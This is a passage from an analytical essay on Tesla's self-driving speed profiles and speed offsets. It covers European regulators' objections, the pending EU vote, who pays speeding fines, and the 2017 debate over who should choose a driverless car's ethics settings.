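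Regulators could argue about the offset because it is a number. Reuters' *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* reported that a Swedish transport authority, in a letter of 30 April 2026, recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla disabled the system's ability to exceed the speed limit. A second Swedish regulator was still working out the country's position. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* also identifies the offset as the sticking point. Regulators would find it much harder to object to Hurry in this way, because the manual says only that the car "drives faster".

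Traficom says the offset is justified because drivers need some flexibility when the car misreads the limit and would otherwise go too slowly. It also cites Tesla's argument that a car travelling exactly at the limit could disrupt faster traffic.

Misread limits are a weaker reason to allow a speed offset than they seem. Suppose the car reads a limit of 100 km/h as 60. An offset of 50% raises the ceiling to 90, close to the real limit, but it also permits 75 km/h on the next street, where the car correctly detects a limit of 50. An offset of 10% raises the ceiling only to 66, which hardly helps. A control that corrected the limit for one stretch of road would fix the error without permitting speeding elsewhere. Contextual speed already covers part of the problem, since it applies when the system is unsure of the limit.

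Tesla's argument about traffic flow has some merit on a motorway but little on a quiet street. Contextual speed could also cause the same upward drift as profiles that match the speed of traffic.

Traficom acknowledges that the offset enables deliberate speeding. Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at the agency, said that speeding is very common in Finland, so the agency must expect it to be very common with this system too. Traficom is therefore assessing how people are likely to use the setting, while NHTSA's statement about Mad Max describes only how people should use it.

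Lowering the speed offset also does not change other parts of the driving style. The agency discussed with Tesla how the system overtakes on two-way roads with bends and hills, where limits are usually between 60 and 100 km/h. A car that overtakes readily on such roads could be dangerous even at or below the speed limit. The agency was also concerned about hands-off driving, because drivers must grip a wheel that may be turning before they can correct the steering.

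### The European vote

The Dutch request needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, for FSD to be available throughout the EU. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* reports that a committee meeting on 6 October had only 25 minutes of discussion scheduled and no vote. At that point, seven countries, including the Netherlands, had approved or recognised the system. Together they have about 12% of the EU's population.

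Support has grown since then. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that the German transport minister favours fast approval and that Tesla has offered to rename the system. It is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Italy's endorsement had brought the total to 12 countries by late November, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026).

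The phrase "three votes short" may be too optimistic, because it leaves out the population requirement. Germany, Italy and the original seven countries together have roughly 44% of the EU's population. The other newcomers raise that figure, but the result could still depend on large countries such as France, Spain and Poland. A country that recognises the Dutch approval for its own roads is also not obliged to vote for it in Brussels.

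The vote may take place on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related changes before EU-wide approval.

Traficom explains that if the Commission authorises the exemption, it must adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which should take about two years. Every manufacturer can then use the technology. If the exemption includes contextual speed and an offset, these could become standard features of European cars. In the United States, any carmaker can already add a faster profile in an overnight update, as Tesla did with Mad Max, and NHTSA then has to decide whether to object.

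China's first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and includes performance requirements and confirmatory tests by outside organisations. According to Digital Trends, it covers Levels 3 and 4, in which the system does the driving under certain conditions. It therefore does not govern the profiles of a Level 2 system.

### Who pays for a speeding offence

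When a Level 2 car speeds, the driver pays the fine, even if the system chose the speed, as in Lambert's case. RDW and NHTSA both hold that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the state's highway patrol said driver-assistance technology does not relieve drivers of their responsibility. The driver had reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

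Unlike a speeding ticket, the blame for a crash can be divided by a court, so a manufacturer may have to pay part of the compensation even when a human was legally driving. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot. A federal judge upheld the verdict, worth about $243 million, in February 2026.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, which would include speeding. A company must take responsibility for the car's driving instead. To be authorised, the car must drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A Level 2 system does not meet that condition, so its driver gets no immunity, whichever profile is selected.

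This rule is simple to enforce, because a police officer does not need to know which software was running. It also gives the driver a reason to supervise. But it works less well when the driver, like Lambert, cannot set a maximum speed.

If Tesla paid every fine, it would have a strong reason to slow its profiles down, but someone who chose Mad Max to drive at 84 mph would be speeding at Tesla's expense. A fairer division would depend on who chose the speed. Drivers would pay if they had set a maximum above the limit or pressed the accelerator, and the manufacturer would pay if the system exceeded the maximum they had set. That would require a numerical speed setting and a record of it that drivers could show to the police, neither of which Tesla's American drivers currently have.

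### Owner, manufacturer or state

In 2017, philosophers and lawyers had a similar debate about who should choose a driverless car's settings for crash dilemmas, in which anything the car does will hurt either its passengers or people outside. Some of their arguments also apply to profiles, although crash dilemmas are rare and extreme, while a profile changes small risks on every trip.

In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose letting the passenger decide whom the car should sacrifice. The passenger would set a control that ranges from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial, to egoistic, which favours the passengers. The manufacturer would provide the control and make sure the car follows it. This leaves the moral decision to the person whose life is at stake, instead of having a programmer make it in advance for everyone.

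Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argue for one ethics setting for everybody. They expect that if people could choose, most would protect themselves, and that this would leave everyone less safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody did. They argue that only an outside authority, such as the state, can secure the result everyone prefers.

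An invented example shows how this could apply to speed. Suppose that choosing a fast profile is worth 2 points to a driver, after subtracting the driver's own added risk, and costs another driver 3 points in added danger. The first driver's result is then:

| First driver's profile | Other driver chooses calm | Other driver chooses fast |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | −3 |
| Fast | +2 | −1 |

The fast profile is better for the first driver in both columns, and the other driver faces the same choice. If both choose the fast profile, each gets −1, though both could have had 0.

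Whether real profiles fit this pattern depends on who bears the risk. If most of the danger falls on the driver, a fast profile may be a poor choice even for a selfish person, and people who choose it have probably misjudged it. Publishing each profile's speed and crash rate could be enough to change their minds. If most of the danger falls on others, better information will not help. The child near a school is the clearest case, since a driver who hits a pedestrian is rarely hurt. Gogoll and Müller's argument is therefore strongest on streets with pedestrians and cyclists, and weaker on motorways, where the driver shares more of the danger.

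The argument also doesn't justify making every car drive identically. Someone who prefers gentle acceleration on an empty road barely affects anyone else. The state has a reason to restrict speed, following distance and the gaps a car accepts, because those settings transfer risk to other people, but it has much less reason to decide how smoothly the car should drive.

Contissa and colleagues' proposal has another problem when applied to profiles, because it makes sense to hold people responsible for a setting only if they know what they are choosing. The positions of the ethical knob have a stated meaning, but Hurry has no stated speed. In practice, the manufacturer makes most of the decision and the driver bears the legal consequences. A percentage offset suits their argument better, although the manufacturer still decides following distance and lane changes.

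Manufacturers have the best information for setting a profile, because they can measure how each version drives and see incidents across the whole fleet. But they also have a commercial reason to favor the people in the car over pedestrians, since a customer may cancel a subscription if the car is too slow.

The state represents those other people, but it works slowly and can only regulate what it can specify. Traficom's assessment shows how difficult it is to specify what a learned policy may do, because the agency could discuss the speed offset as a percentage but had to consider overtaking in terms of typical roads and situations. Speed is easier to specify because the state has already set a limit for every road. Requiring the system to stay within that limit would not forbid anything that is now legal.

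The remaining objection is that drivers sometimes have a good reason to go faster, such as when the system misreads a sign. They could still press the accelerator with the system on. A driver who did so would be choosing the extra speed directly, and it would be fair to expect them to pay any fine.
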